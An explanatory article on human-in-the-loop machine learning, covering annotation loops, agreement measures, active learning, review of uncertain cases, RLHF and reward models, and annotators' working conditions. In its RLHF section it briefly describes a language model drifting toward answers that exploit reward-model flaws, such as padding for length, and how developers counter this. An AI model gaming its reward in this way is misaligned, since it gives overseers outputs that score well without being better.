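# Human-in-the-loop machine learning: how the loops are built, who takes part, and what goes wrong when annotators work alone

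## What is human-in-the-loop machine learning?

Human-in-the-loop machine learning is machine learning in which people repeatedly supply judgments that change what a model learns or what it puts out. A model here is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nearly all machine learning needs people at some point, for example to label which photographs show a cat. In a human-in-the-loop system, the model's results also help decide what people look at next, and their judgments go back into the model. In *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) describe the aim as an accurate model at the lowest cost. They describe the usual procedure as a short cycle of picking out samples that the model fails to recognise, having people annotate them, and training the model on the result.

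### A comment sorter, followed round the loop

Suppose a news site wants to hide personal attacks in its comment section. An editor first writes guidelines, which tell people how to label the comments. For example, an insult aimed at another reader might count as an attack, while a rude remark about a politician does not. A person called an annotator then reads 1,000 old comments and labels each one "attack" or "not an attack". A label is a human judgment attached to a piece of data, so corrections and choices between two answers are labels too. Engineers put 800 of the labelled comments into a training set, from which the model learns which wordings go with which label. They hold back the other 200 as a test set. Because the model never learns from those 200, its score on them gives some idea of how well it will label new comments.

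The model now scores each new comment between 0 and 1. "You absolute moron" gets 0.98, and "Thanks, I've fixed the link" gets 0.01. "Well, you would say that" gets 0.51, and comments like this one, with scores near the middle, go back to the annotator. The engineers add the new labels to the training set and retrain the model. The next version may handle that sort of sarcasm better but have trouble with other comments, which then go back to the annotator too.

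An experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) shows one reason for the site to collect labels in several rounds rather than buy them all at the start. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play video games by showing a person pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, and asking which was better. When they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, their Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. In that test, a program that knew the true score supplied the answers, so human carelessness did not cause the failure. The early comparisons captured only part of what the game rewards, and the player received no new ones as its behaviour changed.

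A real example is the model that Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) built in *Ex Machina* to find personal attacks on the discussion pages of English Wikipedia. They collected labels and trained the model only once, which is the first half of a loop, but practical problems already arise at that stage. Only 0.9 percent of the 37,611 comments they drew at random were attacks, which gave the model few examples to learn from. They therefore added 78,126 comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for attacking others, and about 17 percent of those were attacks. Annotators had to pass a ten-question test to start, and were removed if their accuracy on test questions fell below 70 percent. The researchers split the labelled comments into training, development and test sets, and used the development set to adjust the model's settings so that the test set played no part in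 those decisions.

Engineers call the labels that they treat as correct the "ground truth". But no instrument can settle whether "Well, you would say that" is an attack, so these labels can only record people's judgments. Wulczyn and colleagues built their ground truth from such judgments. To find out how good their model was, they randomly split the people who had labelled each comment into two groups and pooled one group's judgments as the ground truth. Then they compared how well the other group and the model could predict it. The model did about as well as three crowd workers together. The news site has only one annotator, so a sorter that scores 95 percent on the test set agrees with that annotator 95 percent of the time. If the annotator misreads sarcasm in the test set, a sorter with a perfect score will have misread it in the same way.

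### Cohen's kappa

A second annotator provides some check on the first. Inter-annotator agreement is how often two or more annotators give the same label. The raw percentage overstates their reliability, since people who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two annotators, corrects for this chance agreement.

Take 100 comments that readers have reported, and two annotators who each answer the question "Does this break the rules?"

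| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 60 | 10 |
| First annotator: no | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 comments, and each of them says "yes" to 70. If they had handed out their answers blindly at those rates, both would have said "yes" to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the comments and both "no" to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.58. Kappa is then the agreement they reached beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have reached:

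κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 80 percent agreement is therefore only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Correcting for chance agreement lowers the score most when one answer is rare. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), a study of how to measure moderation under European law, reports a small check in which two people labelled 100 comments for personal attacks. They agreed on 96, and kappa was 0.69. Those figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.87, which is what one would expect if each person had labelled about seven comments as attacks. Kappa is much lower than the raw agreement because four disagreements are a lot relative to about seven attacks.

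Published agreement figures are often not corrected for chance. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that annotators comparing answers agreed 72.6 percent of the time. Ignoring ties and assuming that chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, that is a kappa of roughly 0.45. Wulczyn and colleagues also got 0.45, using a related measure that allows for many annotators who each see different items, and noted that other crowdsourced studies of abusive comments had found similar levels of agreement.

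Kappa doesn't measure whether annotators are right, so two who share a prejudice can score 1. A low score may come from carelessness, vague guidelines or an honest difference of opinion, and the number alone is not enough to identify the cause. Kappa also requires two annotators, so it can't be computed for the news site's lone annotator.

### Teaching a model and approving its decisions

Outside machine learning, "human in the loop" usually means a person who approves or overrides a system's decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, reserves "in the loop" for someone who approves each decision and uses "on the loop" for someone who monitors the system and steps in when exceptions arise. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) complain that computer scientists use the phrase for both an annotator whom a learning system repeatedly queries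 for labels and a manager who could, in theory, overrule an algorithm's hiring recommendation.

Baum and Laux distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by what the person's contribution causes. A human in the loop acts as a gate because the process cannot produce a decision without them, as when a computer acts only once somebody approves. A human on the loop acts as a switch because the process produces decisions by default and the human can prevent or change them, as when a computer acts unless somebody vetoes within thirty seconds. Older scales of automation treat these as neighbouring steps, which Baum and Laux think hides a difference in kind. They also argue that oversight in the legal sense is the role of the human on the loop. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything is still a working part of the process but no longer checks anything.

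Baum and Laux confine their scheme to systems in operation, so it does not settle where an annotator belongs, but it can still be tried on the comment sorter. The annotator is a gate for the next version of the model, which can't be retrained without labels, but not for any single comment, which the sorter hides or shows regardless. A person who reviews last week's results and starts a retraining is *on* the loop by their definitions. People in machine learning usually say "in" for all of these roles, which conflicts with Baum and Laux's usage at least half the time.

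Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, go further and doubt that most decision systems contain a loop at all. The term comes from the remote control of machines, where sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine. A system that scores loan applications has no such return path, because its data come from many places and its decisions are not routinely sent back to them. Wilson and colleagues accept that there is a real loop when people give feedback and the model improves. But they insist that learning loops are not designed to provide oversight, and that a company which mentions its "human in the loop" to reassure the public may be exploiting confusion between the two. The paper's title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to this practice.

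They are right on the main point, and the comment sorter shows why. A label an annotator gives on Tuesday may improve the model that runs on Friday, but it doesn't help the reader whose harmless comment the model hid on Tuesday unless the annotator also has the power to restore it. They also say that systems which learn interactively from people are nowhere near deployment in settings of consequence. That is harder to accept, except for the narrow class of systems they had in mind. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that today's language-model systems commonly learn from human feedback.

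Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the two uses of the phrase have begun to apply to the same person. They trace it to aviation, where the human prevents harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an action; and to machine learning, where the human's responses serve as training material. The user of an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks, may now do all three at once. If that user gets tired and approves things without reading them, the approvals may be used to train the next model as though they were deliberate. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read students' chats with an AI and give structured feedback on its answers. This could be overseeing the system or teaching it, depending on how the feedback is used.

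### From active learning to language models

In active learning, the model chooses the items it wants labelled, typically those it is least sure of, and researchers long treated the person labelling them as an "oracle" who answers whatever comes. But when Cakmak and colleagues had people teach a robot in 2010, its constant questions annoyed them, and some reported losing track of what they were teaching. A different tradition started from the user. According to *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, Fails and Olsen brought the term "interactive machine learning" into the study of human-computer interaction in 2003 with Crayons, a program that learned to separate an object from its background while the user brushed over parts of the picture. After every stroke the program showed its new attempt, and users turned directly to the parts it had got wrong. Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira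 and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, still sort the field by whether the system or the person controls the learning.

Researchers next used human preferences to train models for tasks that people can judge but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. Five years later, Ouyang and colleagues applied the idea to language models, with about 40 contractors writing sample answers and ranking the model's own. Their annotators preferred the resulting small model's answers to those of GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Through this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators' preferences shape how chatbots behave. Recently, models have taken over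 some of the labelling too. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes how a language model at Pinterest labels a daily sample of content for policy violations, and how the team validates the model against a "gold set" of reference labels. Errors in a gold set matter more than errors in ordinary labels because everything else is checked against it.

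### What "single annotator" can mean

People who complain about relying on a single annotator conflate at least three situations, and a project can be in one without being in the others.

"Human-in-the-loop" often means that one person labels each item. Ouyang and colleagues divided their comparisons among a team of contractors, but most comparisons went to only one contractor each. Those items had no second opinion, although views varied across the team.

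It can also mean that one person supplied much of a dataset, which a count of contributors doesn't show. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined collections of questions and sentences that researchers use to train and test language software. OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, had 84 contributors, and one of them wrote 24 percent of it. CommonsenseQA had 132, and the five busiest wrote about 70 percent, based on the shares listed in the paper. These people wrote the questions as well as the answers, so their habits could affect the data in more ways than if they had only labeled it.

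In some systems, such as Crayons, a single user's ratings steer the model, and relying on one person may be the whole idea. *Agile Modeling* (2023) presents a system in which someone with a particular visual concept in mind labels images in repeated rounds until they are satisfied with the classifier. Compared with labels from crowd raters, the user's own labels became more valuable as the concept grew more nuanced or difficult. That makes sense if the concept is the user's to define, because a stranger's opinion about what I mean by "cosy" is of little use to me. The same arrangement looks much worse when the model is used to sort other people's pictures or comments.

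### Single and isolated

An annotator who cannot discuss the work with the other annotators is isolated, no matter how many of them label the same item.

Usually only one contractor judged each InstructGPT comparison, but the researchers trained the contractors at the outset and answered their questions in a shared chat room. A contractor who was unsure how to treat a harmful request could ask, and others could see the reply. In the Wikipedia project, at least ten people labelled every comment, but *Ex Machina* describes no channel through which they could have discussed their labels. Ten people puzzled by the same sarcastic remark would each have decided alone how to label it, and the researchers would have seen a split vote without the reasons behind it.

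The difference affects which remedy will help. Adding nine annotators to an item labeled by one provides nine more opinions, but all ten people still have to guess what the guidelines mean. A chat room may clear up the guidelines, but it doesn't ensure that anyone checks the individual labels. It is much easier to find the number of annotators in published accounts than to find out what contact they had with each other. The InstructGPT paper mentions its chat room in half a sentence, and if a paper doesn't mention contact, that is weak evidence that there was none.

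## How are the loops built?

The comment sorter uses the model's uncertainty to choose which comments the annotator sees next. In other loops, a person makes that choice. Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues sort the field into three types by who controls the learning. In active learning, the system keeps control and selects the items for people to label. In interactive machine learning, people and the system interact more closely, as in Crayons. In machine teaching, subject experts control the learning. A botanist, for example, might choose the photographs that show a model how two orchids differ and decide when it has seen enough.

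If the model alone chooses which items to label, based on its own uncertainty, it will pass over the mistakes it makes confidently. If a botanist alone chooses, they will tend to pick the cases that come to mind, and one person then supplies the labels and also decides what gets labeled. Control over selection therefore affects how much one person can shape a model, even when the number of annotators stays at one.

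### Ten patterns

*Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) describes ten recurring designs: four for training a model, four for running it, and two for collaboration, which can accompany any of the other eight. Andersen and Maalej drew the list from the first 100 results of a literature search and from their own projects, and they expect it to be incomplete.

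| Stage | Pattern | What the person does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Active learning | Labels items that the model selects | Tedious at scale; retraining has to be quick |
| Training | Visual interactive learning | Explores a map of the data and labels items of their own choosing | Needs a visual interface, which gets cluttered with large datasets |
| Training | Trick the model | Makes up or alters inputs until the model fails | Extra time and computing for tests and retraining |
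| Training | Prompt-based learning | Writes instructions for a large ready-made model | Several rounds of rewriting; results can mislead |
| Operation | Recommendation system | Makes every decision, with the model's suggestion to hand | Human work grows with every case; risk of blind trust |
| Operation | Active moderation | Decides the cases the model is unsure of | Near-perfect accuracy takes a lot of manual work |
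| Operation | Thumbs up or down | Confirms or corrects predictions while using the system | Corrections distract people from their actual task |
| Operation | Continuous learning | Keeps labelling new data as the world changes | Frequent retraining is expensive |
| Collaboration | Instance-based explanation | Sees why the model made a prediction, or how sure it was | An explanation can make a wrong prediction convincing |
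| Collaboration | Crowd agreement | Labels the same items as several other people, independently | Every item needs several labels |

Andersen and Maalej name no cost for crowd agreement, so the last entry is only what follows from the design.

Several of the patterns make up for weaknesses in others. "Trick the model" targets the confident errors that active learning and active moderation miss. If the comment sorter gives "Bless your heart, you tried" a score of 0.02, neither of those patterns will flag the comment for human review, but someone trying to write polite insults may find the gap in minutes. A model that selects its own training data may also pick near-duplicates or outliers that teach it little, a weakness that visual interactive learning addresses.

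The catalogue covers models that learn from labelled examples and omits RLHF. Active learning, active moderation and RLHF are worth following step by step, because each relies on arithmetic that shows how much depends on the person giving the answers.

### Active learning, step by step

The news site has a large stock of unlabelled comments and an annotator who can label, say, 100 a day. The model scores every comment. A program then ranks the comments by how much labelling each one is likely to improve the model, usually estimated from the model's uncertainty about that comment. The annotator labels the top 100, and the engineers add them to the training set and retrain the model, which then scores the remaining comments again. The cycle stops when the money runs out or the model is accurate enough.

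Entropy is a common measure of uncertainty. If the model gives a comment a probability *p* of being an attack, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. At *p* = 0.5, each half of the formula contributes 0.5, so the entropy is exactly 1 bit. At *p* = 0.9, the two halves are 0.9 × 0.152 and 0.1 × 3.322, which add up to about 0.47 bits. "You absolute moron", which scored 0.98, has an entropy of about 0.14 bits. "Well, you would say that", which scored 0.51, has an entropy of almost 1 bit and goes to the top of the pile.

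With only two labels, entropy ranks comments in the same order as distance from 0.5, so the formula is hardly needed, but it becomes useful with three or more. Suppose the site adds a "spam" label. The model gives one comment probabilities of 0.5 for "attack", 0.5 for "spam" and 0 for "harmless", and gives another 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The highest probability is the same for both, but the first comment has an entropy of 1 bit and the second 1.5 bits, because the second comment's probability is spread over three labels instead of two.

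The near-duplicates arise because the ranking scores each comment separately. Forty versions of the same sarcastic phrase may all score near 0.5, and the annotator will label all forty even though five would have been enough. Andersen and Maalej also warn that the training data and the model come to depend heavily on each other. A batch chosen for one model's uncertainties may be a poor choice for training its replacement. The test set has to stay a random sample, because comments chosen for being difficult would make any model look worse than it is.

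A score of 0.5 has two possible causes, which entropy can't distinguish. The model may have seen too few comments of that kind, in which case a label will help. Or people may disagree about the comment, and the label would then record which side the annotator took. Active learning therefore saves labels on easy comments, where one opinion is enough, but it probably gives a lone annotator the comments on which a second annotator would be most likely to disagree.

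### Sending uncertain cases to people

Active moderation uses the same ranking as active learning, but the label determines what happens to the item rather than changing the next model. The system decides cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a reviewer, whose decision is final. In Baum and Laux's terms, the reviewer is a gate for those cases. Andersen and Maalej give forum moderation as the typical use, such as deciding whether to block a user.

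Suppose a site's model classifies 10,000 comments and gets 1,000 wrong, and 600 of those errors are among the 2,000 comments it is least certain about. By sending those 2,000 to reviewers, the site gives them a chance to correct 60 percent of the errors.

| | Errors in the 2,000 uncertain comments | Errors in the other 8,000 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 600 | 400 | 90% |
| Reviewers right 70% of the time | 600 | 400 | 90% |
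| Reviewers right 95% of the time | 100 | 400 | 95% |
| Reviewers always right | 0 | 400 | 96% |

Reviewers who are right 95 percent of the time halve the number of errors. Reviewers who are right 70 percent of the time introduce as many errors as they correct, because the model was already right on 70 percent of those comments (1,400 of 2,000). The site then pays for 2,000 reviews without reducing the number of errors. Less accurate reviewers would make the system worse.

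Much of the gain in accuracy comes from the ranking. If the site had picked 2,000 comments at random, they would have held only about 200 errors. Reviewers who are right 95 percent of the time would have left 100 errors in that sample, plus the 800 errors elsewhere, for an overall accuracy of 91 percent. The model is also right 95 percent of the time on the 8,000 comments it keeps, so reviewers who are no more accurate than that would gain nothing on average by checking those too, and it would take four times as much work as reviewing the first 2,000.

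The loop depends on reviewers' accuracy on the uncertain comments, but a site could easily measure their accuracy on a random sample instead. Reviewers who are right on 97 percent of the easier comments and 87 percent of the uncertain ones will score 95 percent on a random sample. If they reviewed the 2,000 uncertain comments, they would make 260 errors instead of the 100 expected from a 95 percent score, and overall accuracy would be 93.4 percent. Comments that are hard for a model aren't always hard for people, but sarcasm and missing context are hard for both.

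"Right" here can only mean agreement with somebody's labels, as with the sorter's test score. If the site feeds the reviewed cases back into training, the continuous learning pattern, the next model also learns the reviewers' mistakes.

### RLHF, step by step

Ordinary labels work badly for a chatbot, since no category captures what makes an answer good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the standard process in three stages. First, people write good answers to sample prompts and the language model learns to imitate them. But good answers are slow and expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or creativity don't have a single correct version. So in the second stage, people compare the model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. In the third stage, the language model trains on the reward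 model's scores.

Choosing between two texts is the most common way to collect feedback for this purpose, according to *DxHF* (2025). The annotator has to understand the conversation so far, read both answers, weigh several differences between them and reduce these to one choice. Liu, Shi and Sun take an example from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on chatbots. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that the user should check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer, but it's impossible to tell from the vote whether this was because the name was right, the annotator liked the caution, or the answer was longer.

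To turn such votes into scores, engineers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

With a gap of 0, the chance is 50 percent. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73 percent, a gap of 2 gives 88 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Only the gap enters the formula, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same chance as scores of −3 and −4. A score on its own therefore doesn't show whether an answer is good.

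Engineers usually build the reward model from a language model by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Suppose it starts out giving the Ramaphosa answer 2 and the Zuma answer 1. The formula then gives the annotator's actual choice a probability of 0.73, and the penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. With the scores reversed, the probability would be only 0.27 and the penalty 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the sum of these penalties over all comparisons. In the simplest version, this is logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on the differences between the two answers.

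In the last stage the language model writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The aim has two parts:

average score − τ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved, and τ sets how heavily it counts. Without the second part, the language model could drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. If annotators have tended to pick longer answers, for example, padding may raise the score. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on a language model from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes countering this by adjusting the scores for length and adding a bonus for answers that are both good and concise.

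Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular shortcut that leaves out the separate reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun show why this is possible. For the language model that best meets the two-part aim above, an answer's score depends on how much more likely that model is to give the answer than the starting model was, plus a term that is the same for both answers to a prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Engineers can then put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the model directly on the votes. DPO is simpler to run, but it makes the same assumption about how people choose.

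### One vote per pair

The 73 percent in the Bradley-Terry formula is a rate, and a rate takes more than one vote to estimate. If 100 people compare the same two answers, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the ratio of votes:

| Votes for A | Votes for B | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45 | 0.20 |
| 73 | 27 | 0.99 |
| 95 | 5 | 2.94 |

Suppose only one person compares A and B, as with most of the InstructGPT comparisons. If that person picks A, the record is "A preferred to B" whether 55 or 95 people in 100 would have picked A, and the formula can't recover the difference. Taken alone, a single vote always fits best with the largest gap available. A gap of 1 gives the observed vote a probability of 0.73, a gap of 3 gives it 0.95, and a gap of 10 gives it more than 0.9999.

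Reward models still work because the same parameters score every answer in the dataset, so the models learn from many pairs together. If 1,000 annotators each see a different pair of answers, one concise and one wordy, and 730 choose the concise one, the reward model can learn to score concise answers about 1 point higher. That is a reasonable estimate for pairs of that kind, but it applies to an individual pair only to the extent that the pair resembles the others. Few pairs will resemble one from an unusual question.

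Pooling also hides who disagreed. The 270 votes for wordy answers might come from a group of people who always want more detail, or from people who all lean towards concision but waver. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that the standard formula treats the two cases alike because it assumes that all annotators share the same underlying preferences. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) says that developers have widely made this kind of assumption, often without noticing, and tests how far it holds for annotators.

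The model can account for differences between annotators by giving each one a reliability number, β, which multiplies the gap between the two answers' scores. Someone with a β of 0 chooses at random. With a gap of 1, someone with a β of 1 picks the better answer 73 percent of the time, and someone with a β of 3 picks it 95 percent of the time. This method needs several annotators. If all the votes come from one person, doubling β and halving every gap gives the same predictions, so the data can't show whether the person is careless or the answers are close. Even with many annotators, a single β per person is crude, because someone may be reliable about cookery and unreliable about tax law.

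A large gap also doesn't mean that people care much about the difference. If everyone finds answer A very slightly better and can tell that it is, A wins every vote and the gap is very large. If people have strong preferences but split evenly between the two answers, the gap is zero.

Active learning can also select which comparisons to show annotators. Liu, Shi and Sun show that a comparison is most informative when the two answers differ a lot in the features that the reward model uses but the outcome is uncertain. Their formula measures this uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that one answer wins. It is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.09 when one answer has a 90 percent chance of winning. Some researchers also use active learning to choose which annotator to ask, which is a step towards accounting for differences between annotators, though each still answers alone.

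### Comparisons and checklists

Besides making comparisons, people can demonstrate a task, correct an output or score it against a list of criteria. The type of interaction affects both how well people perform and what data they produce. In *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021) complained that researchers had proposed many types of interaction but rarely discussed how to choose among them.

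*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had practising lawyers judge documents both by comparing pairs and by scoring them against rubrics, which are checklists of specific points that earn or lose marks. A language model wrote the documents for 30 legal tasks, with prompts designed to produce three levels of quality. For each task, the researchers measured how well the resulting order matched the intended one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Comparisons scored 0.91 and rubrics 0.15, and comparisons took less than half the time.

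The gap is so wide that the rubrics may have been poor at detecting the particular differences the prompts created, and other rubrics might do better. The intended order also depends partly on the judgment of one lawyer, with more than 30 years of experience, who decided that these differences realistically imitated junior lawyers' work. But the gap is large enough that these limitations are unlikely to explain all of it, and it appeared with AI judges as well as with people.

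In the same experiment, the lawyers' individual comparisons favoured the intended order only about 67 percent of the time. The near-perfect ranking came from pooling roughly 50 comparisons per task. Single votes were noisy even though the lawyers were experienced and the documents had been deliberately made better or worse.

Yang and colleagues also note that once comparisons have been merged into a ranking, it is hard to recover the reasons behind them. A rubric, by contrast, leaves a record of why a document scored as it did, and others can reuse it.

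### Mixing human and AI labels

Human judgment is expensive, so developers now get many of their labels from other models. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) traces the practice to work in 2022 in which a language model judged which answers were less harmful and people judged which were more helpful. A model can also give a probability with its choice, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. This doesn't necessarily solve the problem of single votes, because the probability reflects the model's confidence, and a figure of 55 percent doesn't guarantee that 55 people in 100 would agree. The textbook recommends AI feedback for well-defined tasks and human feedback where values or subtle context matter.

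Newer methods divide the work by difficulty. In Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues' *RLTHF* (2025), a language model labels every pair and a reward model trains on those labels. The researchers then check how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. Labels it strongly agrees with are probably right, while those it disagrees with despite having trained on them conflict with the general pattern and are probably wrong. The method automatically reverses the most extreme of these and sends the next most extreme to people. A new reward model trains on the corrected and trusted labels, and the cycle repeats. On two standard datasets, this matched the quality of full human labelling with 6 to 7 percent of the human work.

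The obvious danger is a consistent error by the language model. If it always rates longer answers too highly, a reward model trained on its labels will do the same. Their ratings will then match, and the wrong labels will look like the most reliable in the dataset. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a small sample of the most trusted labels, less than 0.1 percent of the data. They found no serious mismatch in their experiments. A check that small should reveal a basic misreading of the task, but I would be surprised if it revealed a mild bias.

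In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested more directly what people contribute. They gathered 40 million comparisons from public sources and eventually trained on 26 million. In the first stage, human annotators verified a "gold" set, and language models labelled a larger "silver" set using similar gold examples as a guide. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones, then used a program to find new pairs resembling those the model had got wrong. After eight rounds of this, the second stage ran without any people.

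In an experiment on the first round, filtering the data with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. A second experiment suggests human involvement by itself explains little of that gain. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, from 71.0 to 71.4. Those who also had notes on each pair, including guidelines for judging it, raised it by 1.1. Those who followed the full procedure, which let them use search engines and AI assistants but left the final decision to them, raised it by 3.2.

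The same annotators worked under all three conditions, on different batches of data. The batches could differ by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point difference may not be a real effect, but the 3.2-point difference is well above that. The resources available to the annotators mattered a great deal. The best "human" labels came from people who were consulting language models, so these figures don't cleanly separate human labels from AI labels.

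Human votes can also train an AI judge, which then does the scoring. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score. The model was trained on two collections of human preferences and some synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reuses that data. Its judge considers the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. One set of votes can therefore shape several models and pass the voters' habits on to them. The more recent *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adds newly collected preference data. Its judge compares every answer with a fixed answer from another company's model and averages its scores over several criteria.

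Developers disagree about whether the written reasoning helps. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies in which generative reward models performed better on unfamiliar cases than Bradley-Terry ones. Yet the best model in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which is fairly small and uses only the Bradley-Terry formula, beat the generative reward models it was compared with. Liu, Zeng and colleagues attribute this to their data. Both could be right, since the two projects changed different things.

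Another way to divide the work is for people to write a rubric and a model to apply it. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), experts had supplied about seven yes-or-no criteria for each of 402 prompts. An AI judge checked a small language model's answers against these criteria, at a total cost of about $12, and the resulting score served as the reward for training the model. The average score in training rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then fell. The experts contributed their judgments only once, at the start, so this is barely a loop by the definition used here. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) instead uses human comparisons to train a model that writes rubrics. After training on those preferences alone, the model's rubrics correctly predicted which of two reports people preferred about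 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Some training needs no human preferences. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could check every answer in the model's reinforcement learning stage, so the developers didn't need a reward model and avoided its errors. This works for mathematics and code, but not for deciding whether a condolence letter is too stiff.

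The largest laboratories still collect human preferences, although they publish few details. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company engages workers through outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and also trains on synthetic data from other models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data among its reinforcement learning data, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists human-preference data. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5's training data more loosely, as including information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Anthropic's passage on crowd workers covers fair pay and safe working conditions, but not how many people judge each comparison or whether they can talk to each other.

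### How many people the patterns need

Nine of Andersen and Maalej's ten patterns can run with one person. For active learning and active moderation, Andersen and Maalej keep the old term "oracle" for whoever supplies the answer, although they acknowledge elsewhere that people make mistakes. RLHF usually involves many annotators, but it can also run with only one annotator judging each pair of outputs.

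Crowd agreement is the exception. Several people label the same item independently, and the system settles conflicts by a fixed rule, such as a majority vote or a scheme that gives more weight to experienced annotators. Andersen and Maalej want the pattern both to bring in different perspectives and to make labels more consistent. Those aims conflict when annotators disagree for good reasons, because a rule that produces one label per item discards the minority's perspective.

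The pattern also gives annotators no way to exchange reasons. Under the instance-based explanation pattern, an annotator may see the model's explanation of its prediction, but not a colleague's explanation of a label. Five people might vote three to two that "Well, you would say that" is an attack, and the site would record it as one. If one of the two dissenters had noticed that the remark was a running joke between old friends, the other four annotators would never find out.

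## Who takes part, and with what power?

An annotator who spots the running joke behind "Well, you would say that" knows something that isn't in the guidelines. Who else takes part in the work determines whether that knowledge gets added. In commercial annotation, the people who write the guidelines often work for a different company from the annotators, and sometimes on a different continent.

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes two annotation firms studied in 2019, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. For one job in Sofia, a Spanish client sent photographs of damaged cars, a PDF of step-by-step instructions and access to a purpose-built labelling platform. Annotators picked the damaged part from a list, drew a polygon around the damage and classified its type and severity. An annotator code-named Ali chose the team, briefed them, answered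 their questions in a Slack channel and reviewed their pictures every day. He didn't know what the pictures were for, and said he didn't ask. Only Eva, the founder, had some idea, as she believed the client was building an app for reporting damage to insurers.

The correct label can depend on its purpose. Suppose a scratch runs from a door onto the panel beside it. If an insurer will price the repair, the door and the panel count as two damaged parts, but if the app only has to detect that a car is damaged, one polygon is enough. When the PDF doesn't cover the case, Ali can't work out the answer from the purpose, so he has to guess or ask Eva, who may have to ask someone in Spain.

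### Who decides what

The usual division of power looks roughly like this, though one person often holds several positions:

| Party | What they decide | What they see | Can they change the guidelines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | What to label and when the work is good enough | The purpose and the finished labels, seldom the annotators | Yes |
| Model developer (often also the client) | How to combine the labels and train on them | The data and the model's test scores | Yes, if they ordered the data |
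| Guideline writer | What counts as each label | The purpose, and whichever hard cases reach them | Yes |
| Vendor or platform | Who gets work, on what terms, and how to check it | Work records, and part of the purpose | By asking the client |
| Team leader or reviewer | Which labels to correct, and how to answer questions | Many annotators' work, sometimes without the purpose | In practice, by interpreting them |
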